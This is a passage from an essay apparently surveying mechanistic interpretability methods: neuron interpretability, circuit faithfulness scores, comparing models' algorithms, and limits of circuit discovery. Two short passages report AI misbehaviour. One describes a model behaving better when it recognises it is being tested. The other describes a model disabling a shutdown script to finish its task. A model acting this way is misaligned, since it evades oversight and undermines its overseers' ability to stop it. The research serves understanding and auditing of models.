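This does not work for neurons, because each one applies its own non-linear step. Suppose two simple neurons, which turn negative sums into zero, have the sums 1 and −1. They output (1, 0). If we rotated the sums by 45° first, they would become (1.41, 0). Neither is negative, so the neurons would leave them unchanged, and rotating back would give (1, −1). The neurons' axes therefore affect what the network computes.

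Individual neurons need not have intelligible jobs. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not natural units for human understanding, and cited a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata helped find some early examples of such neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now attributes this neuron's behaviour to a V shape that cats and cars share.

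Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function and another 7% have two related functions.

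These figures depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He regards this as one job that spread to neighbouring cases. Someone who shares Fodor's suspicion of kinds joined by "or" might call it two. Knowing the neuron's history makes its behaviour less mysterious, but explaining a particular output still requires saying which of the things it detects was present.

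Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, add measurements from a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons do have unrelated roles.

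Shone and Dunlap also answer the objection that representations change from layer to layer. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons behind a fact generally represent concepts related to it. An investigator could therefore recognise most of the candidate neurons without knowing how many of them the model needed to produce the answer.

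The evidence has met with scepticism. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts researchers' understanding of the inner workings of leading models at under 0.01%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objects that the sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from one model. The inneratom-ai study measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep their error within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share to someone trying to explain one output, because it is how many neurons they have to consider as possible causes.

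The argument from superposition also has a gap. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that neurons can respond to mixtures of things for reasons other than superposition. For instance, a network might have no more features than neurons but place them along directions that do not line up with individual neurons. Evidence against superposition is therefore not enough to establish that neurons are the right units, and the direct evidence about what neurons do matters more.

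### Whether a natural basis would settle responsibility

Suppose that neurons are the natural units of a network's MLP layers. An MLP neuron adds its activation *a* times a fixed vector **w** to the residual stream, so a layer's total contribution is

*a*₁**w**₁ + *a*₂**w**₂ + *a*₃**w**₃ + …

with a term for each neuron, apart from any constant. No dictionary is needed, and nothing is left over as it is when a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation imperfectly. Two investigators would have the same list of candidates and could strike out every neuron whose activation was zero. This would remove the kind of disagreement in which one dictionary shows a single active feature and another shows two.

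Even if every neuron had a perfectly clear meaning, behaviour could still be overdetermined. Two such neurons could each be enough to cause a refusal, like the components that added 1.2 and 1.5 in the earlier example. The neurons in Goodfire's *Lion King* demonstration were legible, but that did not show how many of them were needed to change the answer.

Neurons are also only part of a transformer. A complete list of active neurons could omit an attention head that supplied the crucial information, or a backup head that would have supplied it if the first had not.

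Biologists have faced this problem with units that nobody disputes. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Li and colleagues in which mice had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons in both halves of a motor area showed activity that predicted the movement. The halves could have been working independently, duplicating each other, or depending on each other. When the researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Either half could therefore maintain the plan and help restore it in the other, which recordings of undisturbed mice had not shown.

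## Evidence that narrows the candidates

Researchers disagree about whether they need to find the one true explanation of a behaviour or just an explanation that serves their purpose. The answer affects how much evidence they need. A test that leaves several candidate explanations may be enough for an engineer but not for someone investigating an incident.

### Whether the explanation has to be unique

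In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains the decision, recommends choosing a concrete task that tracks progress towards a safety goal, trying the simplest methods first and judging the work by results on the task. The team thinks the field's successes so far came from a very incomplete understanding of the networks, but accepts that more ambitious work might still succeed.

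Anthropic's existing tests showed no misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Many other vectors might have had the same effect, and the team could use this one without knowing whether the model ordinarily used it.

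However, interpreting the 8% requires some knowledge of the mechanism. A vector that made the model behave badly for an unrelated reason would also have raised the rate, and the figure would then be a poor guide to how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

The DeepMind team also investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning led the team to suspect that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This fixes the problem in practice, but it is weaker evidence about why the model disabled the script, because a clear order might have stopped the behaviour whatever its cause. Conversely, Barez and colleagues warn that researchers can find a mechanism, confirm it by intervention and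 still be unable to control the behaviour reliably.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a more demanding goal. They argue that a network that has learned to generalise already contains an explanation of its behaviour in its computations over learned representations, and that researchers should extract it. In their terms, an explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatory faithfulness* if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. A circuit that is merely sufficient for the behaviour can have behavioural faithfulness but lack explanatory faithfulness.

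Their argument adapts Putnam's argument for scientific realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. In the longer version of their paper, they apply this reasoning twice. First, they argue that neural networks predict new cases so well that their internal structures probably correspond to real patterns in the world. Second, they argue that if an explanation correctly predicts the activations in every layer, it is probably close to how the network actually works.

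Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the network's own explanation is unique, but this doesn't follow. Predictive success is a reason to think an explanation is roughly true, and two different explanations can both be roughly true. In the small XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied, two different formulas each passed every interchange test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals, including how much precision they need.

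One description of a run, the complete list of the network's activations on that input, is unique. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "straightforward explanation". It proves that the network gives that output, but it is too long to be illuminating. So there is a definite fact about what happened inside the network, and much of the disagreement is about how to summarise it.

Other critics doubt that explaining models by their causal parts will remain useful for safety. A series of essays on AI safety research forums interprets the Hydra effect as a sign of "the multiple realizability of neural computations". According to one of the essays, *Management of Substrate Sensitive AI Capabilities MoSSAIC 2*, the researchers it criticises assume that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for current methods to remain relevant, and that this structure is a reliable basis for claims about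 safety.

The Hydra effect is a good reason not to use a list of the parts that matter in an intact network to predict how the network will behave when damaged. It is a weaker reason to give up on explaining a single run, because the later layers compensated only after the ablation.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Several tests already exclude particular kinds of false candidate. Transfer tests exclude circuits that work only on the inputs used to find them, content-matched controls exclude neurons whose signal is the same whatever the content, and restrictions on maps exclude matches that a researcher has built into the map. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add three conditions, adapted from the work of the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that a pattern of activity must meet to represent a property:

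- *Information*: a probe can read the property from the activity.
- *Use*: the model does worse at the relevant task if someone removes this information.
- *Misrepresentation*: patching in the activity from an input with the property makes the model more likely to treat another input as having it.

These conditions give the right result in the formality example. Of the layer's three numbers, only the first meets all three conditions, and it is the one the model uses.

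These three conditions don't settle the dispute between Makelov and Wu, however. In Makelov and colleagues' network, the hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*) and the output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The disputed direction **v** = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) meets the information condition because the activation's component along it rises with the input. It meets the misrepresentation condition because patching along it makes the network respond as if the input had changed. It meets the use condition because removing the component along it changes the output. When *x* is 5, this removal leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls from 5 to 2 × (−2.5) + 5 = 0. The unit *h*₃, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the real carrier of the input, also meets all three conditions.

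The use condition can also exclude too much. If two features are each enough to produce a refusal, neither would count as representing harm unless the researcher removed both.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can check whether a method finds the right mechanism by trying it on a network whose mechanism they already know. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes how they build such networks. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so each component has a known job. These weights look unlike those of trained models, so a benchmark called InterpBench uses a second transformer trained to match the compiled one. The training ensures that swapping activations has the same effects in both networks, and penalises contributions from components outside the intended circuit.

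Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the faithfulness score on ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out circuits in pretrained language models. They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of connections. They calculated each circuit's faithfulness from the output probabilities on one set of prompts, then measured how well the circuit reproduced the full model's answers on new prompts. They call a pair *misranked* if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the answers less well.

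When the circuits came from four automated search methods, the share of misranked pairs was as follows.

| What replaces the signals outside the circuit | Pretrained language models | Networks with known mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Values from another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Averages | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Choosing at random would misrank about half the pairs, so the score is informative but unreliable, particularly with zeros. The table is somewhat unfair to averages and zeros because the test on new prompts always used values from another prompt. Many of the misranked pairs were also nearly tied. In the top row, the worse circuit in the pretrained models typically lost only one or two percentage points.

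Other mistakes were much larger. Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit in one InterpBench network with altered versions of it. Zero ablation misranked 72% of these comparisons, and the circuits with the higher faithfulness scores reproduced an average of 61 percentage points fewer of the model's answers.

Geng and colleagues attribute such errors partly to what they call *context distortion*. The components inside a circuit receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals changes what the components compute. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the original signals on some of the excluded connections, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. In 96 cases they found a selection that reversed the ranking, and the reversal also held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring the signals at only about 5% of the places where they entered the circuit was enough,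 typically the excluded inputs to a single component.

This is good evidence that altered signals can produce a wrong ranking. To conclude that restoring signals makes the score more accurate in general, we would also need to know how often the same search can overturn a correct ranking.

In nine of the benchmark's ten networks, circuits found by a gradient-based search method called EAP-IG reproduced the model's answers better on average than the known circuit did. In one network, the known circuit matched 97.8% of the answers and the EAP-IG circuits matched all of them. The circuits were the same size, so any that differed from the known circuit must have left out part of it. The omitted connections may have had no effect, because Geng and colleagues included every outgoing connection of the known components. But if another circuit can reproduce the answers better than the mechanism that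 the network's makers trained into it, reproducing behaviour cannot be the test of which circuit is responsible.

These networks are also an easy case, because their training discourages the backups and duplicates that make it hard to establish what is responsible for a behaviour. A method that fails on them will probably fail on a language model too, but success on them doesn't show that a method can detect redundant causes.

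### Whether two models share an algorithm

Xu's comparison of three language models left open whether they use different algorithms for the task with Mary and John, or one algorithm with different backups. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare models without first working out what algorithm either of them uses. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They therefore compare families of networks:

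1. Make variants of each model by changing components that don't affect the behaviour. The variants should all have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Take two variants of one model and one variant of the other. Measure how well a linear map can turn the activations of one network into those of another.
3. Record whether the first variant is closer to its sibling than to the variant of the other model.
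4. Do the same starting from the other model, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

If the two models share an interpretation, a variant should be closer to its sibling only about half the time. Sun and Toneva express this as a score called *congruity*:

1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

Here *n* is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and *s* is the number of comparisons in which the sibling was closer. Over 100 rounds, congruity is 1 if the sibling is closer in half the comparisons (*s* = 100) and 0 if it is closer in all of them (*s* = 200).

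They first tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that count to detect duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are.

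On the task with Mary and John, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies of the models' circuits. If the result is right, a researcher could study Pythia-160M and apply the interpretation to a model more than ten times its size. A few pairs from different families, such as Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, were more alike than expected, and they do not know why.

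They also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity between the two was higher than the baseline for all words when the next item was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, but not when it was an article or preposition. The baseline was 0.48, which is higher than the average among the sorting algorithms, so scores from different experiments are hard to compare.

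The formula is flawed because its two comparisons can cancel out. Suppose one model's variants are nearly identical and the other's are scattered widely around them. Every variant is then closer to the first model's variants than to the second's. This gives *s* = *n* and a perfect congruity of 1, although the two families are easy to tell apart. Reporting the two comparisons separately would avoid the problem.

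The variants are harder to make for language models than for hand-written algorithms. Sun and Toneva altered components that earlier studies had left out of the circuit for the task with Mary and John. If that circuit is incomplete, or is only one of many, the altered models may not share an interpretation. Under their mathematical guarantee, similar activations imply nearly equivalent interpretations only if the networks that implement each interpretation are much alike. Even a correct finding that two models share an algorithm would not show which of several routes produced a particular answer in either model.

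### From observation to mechanism

Hu and colleagues start from the principle that every result depends partly on how researchers measure it. They then separate five questions that lie between noticing something inside a network and claiming to have found a mechanism:

1. Is the behaviour organised at the level of neurons, features, circuits or something else?
2. Does the network use the information that researchers can read from this unit?
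3. What job does the unit do?
4. How do units with different jobs depend on one another?
5. What stays the same under other conditions and in other implementations?

They treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis that the later answers may overturn. One of their examples from neuroscience shows why question 3 needs more than an ablation. Briefly silencing a brain area in zebra finches disrupts their singing immediately, but after permanent damage to the same area, the singing recovers. The brief silencing also disturbs the areas that receive signals from the silenced area, so the disruption doesn't prove that the silenced area is essential for producing the song.

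Ablation in a neural network resembles brief silencing, because the remaining weights have no chance to adapt. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating what operation a component performs and predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should not. These predictions can rule out a component that only keeps later layers working, because removing it would disrupt many quantities unrelated to the supposed operation.

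The last question leads to a search for *invariants*, the aspects of a mechanism that stay constant. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* similarly argues that on modular addition, the task behind the Clock and the Pizza, networks with different designs and random starting points converge on the same algorithmic and geometric solution.

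An invariant is a property that all the implementations share. It helps predict how a new network will work because it leaves out details specific to any one network. Without those details, it is less useful for explaining a particular output, since it cannot show which implementation produced that output.

### The assumptions behind recovered features

Activations alone may fit more than one set of underlying variables, however much data a researcher collects. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* cites mathematical work from 1999 and 2019 to argue that learning from unlabelled data cannot identify a unique set without further assumptions about how the variables are structured.

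For example, suppose that a layer's two numbers are independent hidden variables *a* and *b*, which follow bell curves of the same width. The mixtures (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2 are then also independent and follow the same bell curve, so nobody could tell from the activations which pair was the original. But if *a* and *b* are usually zero and rarely active together, most activations will lie on two lines, which show the original directions.

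Sparse autoencoders rely on assumptions of this kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that these autoencoders assume features are usually inactive and lie along directions, and that the TopK design also assumes features are rarely both weak and important. Someone who uses TopK to investigate an incident may therefore exclude a weak but decisive feature from the start.

Interventions can provide further evidence, since later layers may respond differently to a change in *a* than to a change in a mixture. Another option is to choose the simplest explanation that fits, but Méloux and colleagues note that simplicity and similar criteria do not always leave only one explanation. Simplicity is also a better reason for choosing between two descriptions of the same mechanism than for deciding which mechanism a network used, because training can produce a network with three redundant routes to an answer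 even though a network with one would be simpler.

### The cost of checking every circuit

Even if a definition allows only one right answer, finding it may take too long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the circuit-finding problem are intractable, including the search for the smallest circuit sufficient for a behaviour. No known method can solve these versions efficiently for every network.

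A step-by-step search can miss the smallest circuit. Suppose a model refuses when its components' contributions total more than 1, and three components contribute 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2. A search that removes the largest component first is left with two that add up to 1.2. It cannot remove either without stopping the refusal, so it ends with a circuit of two, although the component it removed would have been enough by itself. Testing every combination would avoid this mistake, but the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small alone have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

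Proving that a component is part of *every* sufficient circuit is also difficult, because removing it from the full network is not enough to show this. Suppose that components A and B each contribute 1.2 and C contributes −0.5, for a total of 1.9. Removing A lowers the total to 0.7 and stops the refusal. But removing both A and C leaves B's 1.2, which is enough for the model to refuse, so B is a sufficient circuit that does not include A.

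These hardness results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may have regularities that make the search easier. They also matter less in an incident investigation, because the smallest sufficient circuit need not be the responsible one. They are a greater obstacle to claiming that a circuit is unique. A researcher can confirm that a circuit produces an output by running it once, but showing that no other circuit could have produced it requires ruling out every other combination of components.
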